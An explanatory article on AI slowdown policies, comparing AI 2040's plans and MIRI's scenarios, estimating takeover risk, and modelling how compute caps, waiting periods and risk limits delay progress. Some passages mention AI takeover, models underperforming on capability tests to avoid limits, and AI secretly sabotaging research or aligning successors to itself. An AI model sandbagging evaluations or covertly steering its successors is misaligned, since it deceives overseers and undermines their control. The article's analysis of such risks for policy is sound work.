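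The timing of events depends partly on how quickly the governments raise the ceiling, which is part of the recommendation, and partly on how much compute it takes to reach the level of top human experts, which is a prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the same policy would lead to the second pause earlier or later than 2035.

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reports that many readers struggled with this mixture. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped to improve the plan, called it an optimistic forecast and complained that readers could not tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

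Critics have attacked the economic predictions hardest. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario included 50 percent growth in a single year, and thought even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a country as rich as the United States. The authors also call their economic numbers uncertain. Plan A's schedule for AI capabilities does not depend directly on these numbers, but the story's politics might. Voters in the story put up with AI taking their jobs partly because of the dividend, which would be smaller in a poorer world.

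### Takeoff length and risk under each plan

Lifland compared the plans in *Comparing Possible Plans*, a supplement to the scenario. Hamamoto gives Lifland's median estimates for each plan, assuming the United States attempts it from early 2029. Takeoff in this table starts with AI that automates coding and ends with AI that could take over from humans. It can therefore end before superintelligence, which is why Plan A's takeoff lasts about six years even though the scenario doesn't reach superintelligence until 2040.

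| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% |
| B, sabotage of China | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| C, leading company burns its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% |
| D, race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% |
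| S, shutdown | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

Lifland separated Plan C+ from Plan C. Under Plan C+, regulation slows American developers by at least two months, while Plan C requires only a one-month slowdown and leaves the decision to the leading company.

The estimated chance of avoiding takeover does not rise in proportion to the length of takeoff. Takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the chance rises from 25 to 40 percent. The extra weeks alone could hardly explain that gain. Most of it probably comes from how the leading company uses its lead, and perhaps also arises because a company willing to slow down is more careful in other ways. Under Plan A, takeoff lasts twice as long as in the violent version of Plan B, and the chance is 22 percentage points higher.

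Plan A's takeoff is six times as long as Plan D's, and it also includes far more safety work. Under Plan D, safety researchers get the equivalent of 500,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) running for a year and do about 200 researcher-years of work. Under Plan A, they get 200,000 times as much compute, equivalent to 100 billion H100s running for a year, and do 5,000 times as much work, about a million researcher-years. Someone who copied only the six-year takeoff, without the extra safety work, should not expect Lifland's 72 percent.

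Avoiding takeover does not guarantee a good result either. Assuming a great future requires that AI does not take over, Lifland's estimates give Plan A a 58 percent chance of a great future if humans stay in control, and Plan D 40 percent. The authors worry that a company head or president with obedient superintelligence could become a dictator, and Plan D does little to prevent this.

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. He and his co-authors give different estimates. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of AI takeover at roughly 70 percent, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about even, Brendan Halstead at a third and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20 percent. Lifland's median in the supplement instead implies a 60 percent risk.

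They are almost as far apart on racing, with estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D ranging from 10 percent (Kokotajlo) to 55 percent (Greenblatt). For Plan A, the estimates range from 70 to 81 percent. Choosing Plan A over Plan D would therefore raise that chance by at least 60 percentage points for Kokotajlo and at most 26 for Greenblatt. They mostly agree about how safe a verified slowdown would be, so the value they place on slowing down depends on how dangerous they think the race is.

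All these figures assume that a government attempts the plan. Every author who gave odds on which plan will be attempted considers Plan D the most likely.

The table has no figures for Plan S, but the authors write that it might be better than Plan A and that regulators with little expertise would find it harder to get wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse eventually. The race would then restart with less safety progress, because researchers would have had less advanced AI to study.

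### Four scenarios from MIRI

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described a different set of choices a year earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Their four scenarios are broad descriptions of how governments might respond to advanced AI, and in each one a different decision determines the pace of AI. The scenarios have no dated events, no common fork and no estimates of how long takeoff would last.

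| MIRI's scenario | What sets the pace | Closest plan in *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments jointly decide when to stop frontier AI work | S |
| US National Project | The American government decides how fast to run its own programme | B, but with less slowing down |
| Light-Touch | Companies decide, under competition and little regulation | D |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries decide how much progress by a rival they will tolerate | None |

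In the Off Switch and Halt scenario, governments first build the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development and only later use it. Building that capacity doesn't slow development by itself, so the scenario contains two decisions. Governments could agree to build it while still disagreeing about when a halt should start. Plan A reverses the order. Its governments pause training in 2029 and develop better ways of checking each other during the pause.

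In the US National Project, the American government races to develop advanced AI and to gain control over AI development worldwide. Plan B also has a national project, but it calls for the United States to use the time it gains for safety. The two projects look the same from outside because other governments would find it hard to see whether the president is using the project's lead to slow down.

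The Threat of Sabotage scenario has no real counterpart in *AI 2040*. In Plan B, America attacks to stay ahead, whereas in MIRI's scenario countries threaten one another's AI projects. The fear of attack can hold everyone back even if nobody attacks. Each developer then slows down because of what its rivals might do, without having chosen a slower pace or signed an agreement. For a developer, the pace is close to an outside driver, although it results from other people's decisions.

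MIRI's set also has no equivalent of Plan C, in which a company uses its lead to slow down briefly, or Plan A, in which an agreement lets AI advance to the level of top experts under supervision. Barnett and Scher consider every scenario except the Off Switch and Halt unacceptably dangerous, and MIRI later drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a halt might last decades. The two sets divide the same possibilities according to what their authors think matters. The AI Futures Project distinguishes several speeds between racing and stopping, while MIRI mainly separates stopping from everything else.

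### Slowing together, alone or by holding back a rival

The example of Halden, the fictional company with a four-month lead, shows why these distinctions matter. As before, its milestone needs 24 months of unaided research, and it can use the new model (a multiplier of 3) or last year's (1.5). The same numbers apply to the rival once it reaches Halden's January position. Suppose also that sabotage halves its victim's speed. The table gives the number of months from the directors' meeting until each company reaches the milestone.

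| Decision | Halden | Rival | First arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Halden slows alone | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Both slow by agreement | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Halden slows and sabotages the rival | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| Halden slows and both sabotage each other | 32 | 24 | 24 |

Halden does the same thing to its own research in the second, third and fourth rows. A fork with only "race" and "slow down" would put all three rows in one branch, although the world reaches the milestone at different times and a different company gets there first.

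When Halden slows alone, the first arrival is delayed only by its four-month lead. Slowing further would not add to the delay, because the rival would still arrive after 12 months. This is why Plan C adds so little to Plan D in Lifland's estimates. The leading company can choose how to use its lead but cannot extend it, so if the followers are a few weeks behind, it has only those weeks to use.

An agreement removes this limit because both companies slow down and Halden keeps its lead. The companies could slow down further without either losing its place, as long as each believes the other is complying. In Plan A and Plan S, the length of the slowdown therefore depends on how long the agreement lasts rather than on the size of the lead.

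Sabotage produces the same delay in the fourth row without the rival's consent, but it works only if the rival does not hit back equally hard. When both sides sabotage each other, the milestone comes later than in any other row, and the rival reaches it first because only Halden is also holding itself back. Halden's directors would then have a strong reason to stop slowing down and start using the new model, which is the feared distortion of Plan B. The example leaves out the risk of war, the plan's main drawback.

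*AI 2027* combined all three methods. A company that slowed down as OpenBrain did, but without cyberattacks on its rival or extra compute, would probably have lost the race.

Governments can also move between these branches after the fork. Plan C in *AI 2040* begins with negotiations for something like Plan A and becomes a slowdown by one company when the negotiations fail. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that the opposite order may be better, starting with rules for American companies and then trying to extend them internationally. The group argued that slowing American companies would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers would have fewer advanced models to learn from and fewer leaked algorithms to use. A slowdown at home would then help the rival less than the Halden example suggests, because that example assumes the rival's speed does not depend on Halden's.

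According to thezvi, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and push ahead anyway. But he thinks attempting it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes has a chance.

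## How a decision is turned into a change of speed

In the Halden example, slowing down meant keeping last year's model instead of using the new one. A government can lower a company's multiplier only indirectly, by ordering it to use fewer chips, keep a new model from its researchers for some weeks or postpone a training run. A scenario writer then needs to know how many months of delay each order would cause, and intuition is a poor guide to this. Taking away nine tenths of a developer's compute may make takeoff about six times as long, while postponing a large training run by six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

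### Labour, compute and diminishing returns

Most models of AI progress start from a relation between the speed of research and its two main inputs:

$$\text{research speed} \propto L^{\alpha} \times C^{\zeta}$$

L is research labour, C is compute, and the exponents α and ζ measure how strongly research speed responds to each. Both exponents are normally below one, so returns diminish. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the compute makes research only 1.4 times as fast, and a company that loses three quarters of its chips still does research at half its former speed. This is a Cobb–Douglas function. It is convenient for policy because the same proportional cut has the same proportional effect, whatever a company started with.

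METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) builds a complete forecast on this relation. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Model, and used 8 parameters instead of 33. His main equation is

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}}{S^{\beta}}$$

The left side is the growth rate of S, the efficiency of the developer's algorithms. On the right, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Humans concentrate on the remaining tasks, so if AI does half the tasks, the human staff is twice as productive. Kwa guessed that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, which makes labour 1.33 to 2 times as productive. The term at the bottom represents ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces half the growth once algorithms are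 four times as efficient. As effective compute (C multiplied by S) grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve, which creates a feedback loop between better AI and faster research.

In Kwa's ranges, the exponents on labour and compute add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour accounts for 12 to 35 percent of the total, so the exponent on compute is between about 0.5 and 0.9. If a developer keeps its staff but loses four fifths of its compute, its research becomes 2.3 to 4.1 times slower. The loss also slows later research, because effective compute grows more slowly and AI takes over fewer research tasks than it otherwise would have. Kwa describes his parameter values as educated guesses, drawn from other models and from asking around.

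Kwa and the AI Futures Project disagree about the shape of the function. Under Cobb–Douglas, unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. The AI Futures Project finds that implausible, so its model makes it harder to compensate for a shortage of labour or compute with more of the other. Kwa answers that unlimited compute might allow enormous speed, and that the ratio of compute to labour changes only ten- to a hundredfold in the period that matters. For slowdowns, this means that if compute and labour are poor replacements for each other, very deep cuts in compute slow progress more than a constant exponent suggests.

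### A fivefold cut in compute

Suppose that Halden loses four fifths of its chips, and that the speed of research labour and the amount of compute both have an exponent of 0.5. While people do the research, the cut doesn't change their number or speed. It only reduces the compute for their experiments, so algorithmic progress slows by a factor of $5^{0.5}$, or about 2.2.

Once AI does the research, the cut reduces labour too, because the AI researchers run on the same chips. Halden can now run only a fifth as many copies. Each copy thinks as fast and as well as before, and the loss of copies matters less than an equal loss of speed, since many copies working side by side duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. If the number of copies counts with an exponent of 0.5, cutting it fivefold is like making the whole workforce $5^{0.5}$ times slower. Labour itself has an exponent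 of 0.5, so the effect on research is $5^{0.25}$, or about 1.5. The two effects multiply:

$$5^{0.5} \times 5^{0.25} = 5^{0.75} \approx 3.3$$

| Who does the research | Slowdown from fewer experiments | Slowdown from fewer researchers | Total | Time for 12 months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.2 | None | 2.2 | 27 months |
| AI | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 40 months |

The same rule therefore gains more time after AI has taken over the research than before. The survey answers behind *AI 2027* imply different exponents, about 0.43 for compute and 0.32 for extra AI researchers, but these also add up to 0.75. The true figure could well be higher, because chips for experiments become the scarce input when AI labour is plentiful. Raising the exponent on compute from 0.5 to 0.65 stretches the 12 months to 51.

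However, perhaps half of the known algorithmic advances in AI would have been possible on eight H100 chips, a tiny number by today's standards. A developer with few chips can still have good ideas, but it has more trouble finding out which of them work at a large scale. A list of successful advances also leaves out the failed experiments that came before them.

A temporary cut costs less time than it lasts. In six months at 3.3 times below normal speed, Halden makes 1.8 months of progress, so it loses 4.2 months. In general, a cut that lasts D months and slows research N times costs $D \times (1 - 1/N)$ months. Halden may even win back part of the loss afterwards. Its algorithms are less advanced than they would have been, so the next improvements are easier to find. (Chips and ideas that pile up during the cut, the overhang, can speed up the recovery further.)

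### Smaller training runs

The calculation so far covers only algorithms, but a company with fewer chips also has less compute for training. The result depends on how a model represents this. Most takeoff models multiply the total training compute a developer has accumulated by the efficiency of its current algorithms. Dividing the accumulated compute by ten to represent a tenfold cut exaggerates the slowdown, because the developer's best system becomes much worse overnight in the model, even though the company still has its weights. Leaving the accumulated compute alone while algorithms keep improving makes the cut seem to slow progress by half or less, because each new algorithm also improves the training that the company did years ago.

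It is more realistic to treat training as a flow. Each day's computing adds to the developer's effective compute, E, at the quality of that day's algorithms. If P is the computing power used for training, then

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = P \times S$$

Now suppose the developer loses chips by a factor k across experiments, AI researchers and training, and let N be the resulting slowdown. Research effort falls by $k^{e}$, where e is the combined exponent for experiments and AI labour. With fewer chips for training, the company needs better algorithms than before to reach any given capability level. The growth rate of E is $PS/E$. At the same level of E, P is k times smaller and the growth rate is N times smaller, so S must be $k/N$ times larger. Better algorithms are harder to improve, and this slows research by a further factor of $(k/N)^{\beta}$. Putting the two effects together gives

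$$N = k^{e}\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{\beta}, \quad \text{so} \quad N = k^{\frac{e+\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

With e at 0.65 and β at 0.5, a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of 5.8 and a fivefold cut by a factor of 3.4. If ideas never get harder to find (β is zero), only the loss of research effort matters. If they get harder to find very quickly, algorithms can hardly make up for lost chips, and a tenfold cut slows progress nearly tenfold.

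A simulation with the AI Futures Model, altered to treat training in this way, finds that a tenfold cut in compute slows takeoff by a median factor of about 6, with an 80 percent range from 3.5 to 8. At the median, a takeoff that would have lasted one year lasts about six. The slowdown varies only between about 5.2 and 6 depending on when during takeoff the cut comes. If the cut comes two years before AI automates coding, the median falls to about 5, because people still do much of the research at that point and cutting compute does not reduce human labor.

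The factor of 6 is relative to a developer whose compute and staff stay at their earlier level, so it understates how far a rival with a growing chip supply would pull ahead. The simulation also treats training as one endless run, but real developers sometimes train a new model from scratch. This takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut would probably delay progress somewhat more than the simulated one. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress. The effect of compute on research is also uncertain, since the AI Futures Project estimated it by polling AI researchers.

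### Slower growth in compute

Governments can also slow the growth of the chip supply without restricting a developer's existing chips, for example by limiting new data centres. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate.

One theory assumes that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute developers use for experiments, with ideas becoming harder to find over time. When compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to that growth rate. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Combined with the theory, this implies that their growth rates are proportional, so if compute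 grows half as fast, time horizon also grows half as fast.

All else equal, each doubling of training compute should therefore raise time horizon by the same proportion in every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each company trained several sizes of model with nearly the same algorithms. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after they gave each model family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute raises time horizon by roughly 37 percent.

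The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly, perhaps, because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, which was too little for the larger models. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 percent. Whitfill and colleagues still did not consider the evidence decisive, since it comes from two model families. They also inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does.

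They then applied the relation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. AI that completes week-long tasks half the time would be delayed by only two years, because more of the progress towards it happens while compute is still growing fast. If the flattening for large models is real, however, this delay also becomes seven years.

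Nobody chose that slowdown, but the same relation applies if a government imposes one. If a company loses nine tenths of its compute and its supply then grows four- to fivefold a year as before, every later milestone comes about 17 to 20 months late. If compute instead grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a milestone four years away moves to eight years away, and one eight years away moves to sixteen. A limit on growth therefore causes a shorter delay than the single cut at first, but a longer one later.

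Whitfill and colleagues assumed that chips, not labour, limit algorithmic research. When they added human researchers as a second input, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the theory. If enough of them could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips, limits on compute growth would delay the later milestones by less than the paper estimates. Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecasts hold only until such a feedback loop begins.

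### A full pause

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four kinds of rule that the US government could impose on American companies. The simplest is a temporary halt to improvements in frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers.

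In the formula for temporary cuts, a complete halt makes N infinite, so a six-month pause delays progress by six months. In a real pause the delay would be a little shorter, because companies could generate training data beforehand and human researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project therefore sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has rules that allow training to restart.

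A pause holds AI at the capability level it has reached on the day the pause starts, and whether the extra time is useful depends on that level. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses the term "critical window" for the range of capabilities just below the dangerous ones. Within it, researchers can study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and AI can do much of the safety work. A six-month pause that ends before AI enters the window delays everything after it by six months but does not lengthen the window.

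Suppose Halden's models would spend four months in the critical window at full speed. An early six-month pause would leave that at four months, while a fivefold cut in compute during the window would lengthen it to about 13 months. A long stay has its own risks, since thieves get more time to steal the weights and more people gain access to powerful systems. The essay also notes that nobody knows exactly where the window starts, which makes a pause hard to time. It favours restrictions that a government can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in, perhaps with a full pause at the most valuable moment.

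### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

Under the AI Futures Project's second option, each company would devote at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check these percentages.

Publication matters because safety research is hard to tell apart from capabilities research. If a company uses the 25 percent for capabilities research, it pays for the chips and its competitors share the results. The proposal starts with a minimum of about 5 percent and raises it once auditors have learned how to run the system. Full publication could make the research less relevant to companies' real systems, because they would keep their best algorithms out of experiments that everyone can read. The AI Futures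 Project would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data or buy data that AI has generated outside the company, since otherwise a customer could do their research for them.

In its modelling, the group assumes that the published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. The rule therefore leaves Halden with the equivalent of 10 percent of its compute for research and training. If Halden would otherwise have used half its chips for this, the cut is fivefold, and 12 months of progress takes about 40 months. If it would have used 80 percent, the cut is eightfold, and the same progress takes about 57 months. The same rule slows a company with few customers more than one that uses most of its chips to serve them.

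A minimum share does not limit the total number of chips. If Halden's stock of chips grew fivefold in the year after the rule began, its research would have as much compute at the end of that year as it had just before the rule, but only a fifth of what it would have had without the rule.

### Why a constant cap buys most of its time early

A constant cap on research compute lengthens each stage of takeoff by roughly the same factor. Most of the extra months fall in the early stages, which are the longest because AI speeds up research less at that point. For example, a cap that tripled the length of every step in the race ending of *AI 2027* would add the most months to the early steps.

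| Step in the race ending | Months at full speed | Months with the cap | Extra months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Ten of the 18 extra months come before AI can fully replace the best human researcher, and only two come in the last step. The AI Futures Project considers this backwards. The danger is greatest late in takeoff, and extra time is most valuable then because more capable AI can do more of the work on alignment and on adapting institutions. Starting a cap earlier makes the problem worse, since it mainly lengthens the period before AI automates coding and adds less time to takeoff itself. The early months still give companies time to improve security before they have anything very dangerous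 that could be stolen, and give regulators practice.

A government could correct the imbalance by lowering the share for capabilities research as AI improves. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring the capabilities of internal models, perhaps with the Epoch index and private tests, and adjusting the minimum shares accordingly. Companies might make their models underperform on the tests to avoid stricter limits. The group expects auditors to detect this by training the models on AI research tasks and checking whether their scores jump.

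IFP, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version. Analysts would first decide which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and at what threshold. Policy would push compute and staff out of those activities only after companies crossed the threshold, and would move them into uses such as serving customers and developing new applications. This avoids wasting a slowdown on low capability levels, but it depends on setting the threshold correctly.

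A tax on research compute works more gradually than a cap. Companies keep their most valuable experiments and give up the others. The essay on slowdown design would use a hard cap on total research compute against sudden risks such as misalignment, and a progressive tax below it against harms that grow more smoothly. With a tax, the government sets the price but has to guess how much research companies will give up. A cap fixes the amount of compute directly, but its cost is uncertain. A tax also weakens over time, because companies will pay more as research becomes more profitable. As a backup, the essay adds a limit on single training runs, which on its own would leave most research untouched.

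### Older models and waiting periods

Under the AI Futures Project's third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months earlier. The supply of chips doesn't change, but researchers have to use weaker AI. A shorter waiting period works the same way. The project suggests choosing either this rule or the compute shares.

Halden's new model makes research three times as fast, and last year's makes it 1.5 times as fast. If Halden has to wait two months before using the new one, its researchers complete three months of unaided work in that time. With the new model, they would have needed one month. The two-month wait therefore costs one month. If the old multiplier is $m_1$, the new one is $m_2$ and the waiting period is W, the delay is

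$$W \times \left(1 - \frac{m_1}{m_2}\right)$$

When the new model is only slightly better than the old one, a waiting period slows research very little. When the multiplier jumps from 25 to 250, as it does late in takeoff in *AI 2027*, the company loses 90 percent of the progress it would have made during the waiting period. New models may also arrive faster than the waiting periods expire, leaving researchers several generations behind. In the race ending, the multiplier rises from 4 to 250 between March and November 2027. A nine-month rule would have prevented this, because in November the company would still have been using models from before March.

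According to the AI Futures Project's modelling, the nine-month rule gives faster progress than the compute shares at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. It has the largest effect if takeoff is fast, which is when people worry most. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate research has little reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The rule also delays the point when AI is capable enough to sabotage research or secretly align its successor to itself, and it could lead companies to release models to the public before their own researchers use them.

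Auditors would have to decide whether a task counts as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. This boundary already matters for the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic adopted as an experiment in late 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt from it.

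### The estimates of December 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the law require waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Model to estimate the effect of such rules. The table gives the estimated median delays for two milestones. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and the second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

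| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the time AI fully automates its own research, the delay is about as long as one waiting period, even though several generations of models have had to wait. This fits the formula, because the gaps between successive models are still small then. By the second milestone, the delay is nearly twice the waiting period. Unlike a constant cap, a waiting period therefore adds about as much time after full automation of research as before it.

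Lifland's calculation for 60 to 90 days generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal was for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements that each fell short of that and be delayed less. For the 14-day period, Lifland assumed that the company kept to it throughout takeoff. He considered both periods helpful but too short.

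Anthropic had also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Lifland's median estimate is that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The postponement is three times as long as the 14-day waiting period but achieves much less, because it affects one training run while the waiting period applies to every new model. Meanwhile, human and AI researchers keep looking for better algorithms, and the company can keep improving its existing models with further training. The compute involved is also modest. As at OpenAI, final training runs took a small share of research compute at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

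The estimate of two or three days may be too low, partly because the AI Futures Model has no separate training runs. It treats progress as continuous, so delaying a run only slightly reduces the compute that accumulates. But some abilities may need a new base model, and the company would then get those abilities six weeks late, however good its research was in the meantime.

### A limit on assessed risk

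The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits the risk each company may create, rather than restricting chips or models directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company's activities are to cause a catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that risk below a maximum. In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in AI takeover. The group supposes that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while America stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this allows each a risk of about 1 percent per month.

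The arithmetic works for an 18-month takeoff, in which three companies that each run a 1 percent risk every month have a 42 percent chance of at least one disaster. But if the limit makes takeoff last 30 months and the companies stay at 1 percent, the chance rises to about 60 percent. The monthly limit would have to fall as takeoff gets longer, or the slowdown would raise the total risk it was meant to reduce. The group admits that even 1 percent a month is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

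A risk limit doesn't slow companies by a fixed number of months. A company can go at full speed while assessors judge the risk to be low, but has to slow down or make its work safer when they judge it to be high. The limit therefore adds time mostly late in takeoff, when the AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable. Companies could also reduce their risk by switching to a safer but less efficient kind of AI. If the safer algorithms are ten times less efficient, a company gives up about 17 months of algorithmic progress at the fivefold yearly growth that METR takes as its starting point. No company would make that switch voluntarily under a compute cap, but under a risk limit it could be the way to keep working that sets the company back least.

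A risk limit depends heavily on the assessors. Companies would press them for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use its influence over them to punish a company it disliked. A limit on near-term risk also gives companies little reason to fund alignment research that will produce results years later. In August the AI Futures Project considered the risk limit the best option if regulators could execute it well. By December it had published a post arguing that pacing based on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) was not the right approach for now. Lifland was by then arguing for caps on research compute over the capability thresholds tied to safety measures that Amodei preferred.

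### How far to trust the months

The results come from a model whose parameters are only partly based on data. The rest are intuitive guesses, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), the group's description of an earlier version. The model divides progress into three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires research taste (skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results), and then improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The third stage accelerates without extra chips if research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, a waiting period matters much more, because each new model is a much better researcher than the last.

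The model also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. If companies are limited by a shortage of good data rather than chips, a cap on compute slows them less than the model predicts. The model does not include AI that automates chip design, chip production or the rest of the economy. Over a slowdown of several years, such automation could increase the supply of chips considerably and weaken any rule that limits only the share of chips used for research. The model does not predict whether companies will obey such rules.

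Estimates of delay are more reliable than estimates of dates in one respect. To estimate a policy's effect, modellers run the model with and without the policy and keep the other parameters the same, so much of the error in those parameters cancels. That error can be large. Kwa pointed out that changing one parameter, which controls whether longer tasks become progressively easier for AI to master, can move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The remaining error comes from the length and steepness of takeoff. In the December 2025 description, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 40 percent chance that it would take more than three. A rule that adds four months makes a large difference to the first kind of takeoff but would be hard to notice in the second.

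The group also shortened its forecasts again in November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below one half. Waiting periods and compute caps have most of their effect during takeoff, and Kokotajlo wrote in the 2025 description that he trusted the model less about the speed of takeoff than about when it would start.

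## What can end a slowdown

A compute cap or a waiting period delays AI development only while governments enforce it and companies obey it. It can break down if rivals who kept going catch up, which makes it look pointless to those still complying, or if someone continues the forbidden work in secret. Even a slowdown that ends on schedule can do harm if chips and ideas accumulate in the meantime and progress jumps when the limits are lifted.

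### Why rivals make each other less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

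A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and avoids disaster. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. If a rival wins safely, the losing teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and they all take full precautions. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. How careful the teams are then depends on what they know:

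- If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, every team chooses $s = \mu/(ne)$.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses $s = c/(1 + e(n-1))$.
- If everyone knows every capability and enmity is total, the leading team sets s equal to its lead over the runner-up. If it took more care than that, the runner-up could win by dropping all its precautions.

In each case s is capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when enmity is total and capability varies over twice as wide a range as safety (μ = 2).

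| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised that knowing more about the teams' capabilities increases it too. A team that knows it is weak can win only by being reckless, and a leader that knows a rival is close cannot be very cautious without risking its lead. Teams without this information have to plan for an average rival.

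If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is below about 0.14, adding a third team to a race between two makes the winner slightly more careful. This is because the best of three teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two, and a stronger team can take more precautions.

MIRI's draft agreement cites the paper to explain why company heads who fear catastrophe race anyway. They face a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but loses by slowing alone.

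The finding about knowledge does not apply directly to inspections under a treaty, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Inspectors learn how advanced the other side is, but they also learn whether it is keeping its promise, which gives each side a reason to keep its own. The finding does apply if the treaty collapses. Plan A, the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, makes AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. If the agreement failed, there would be many teams with tiny leads, all knowing how advanced the others were, which is the most dangerous combination in the table.

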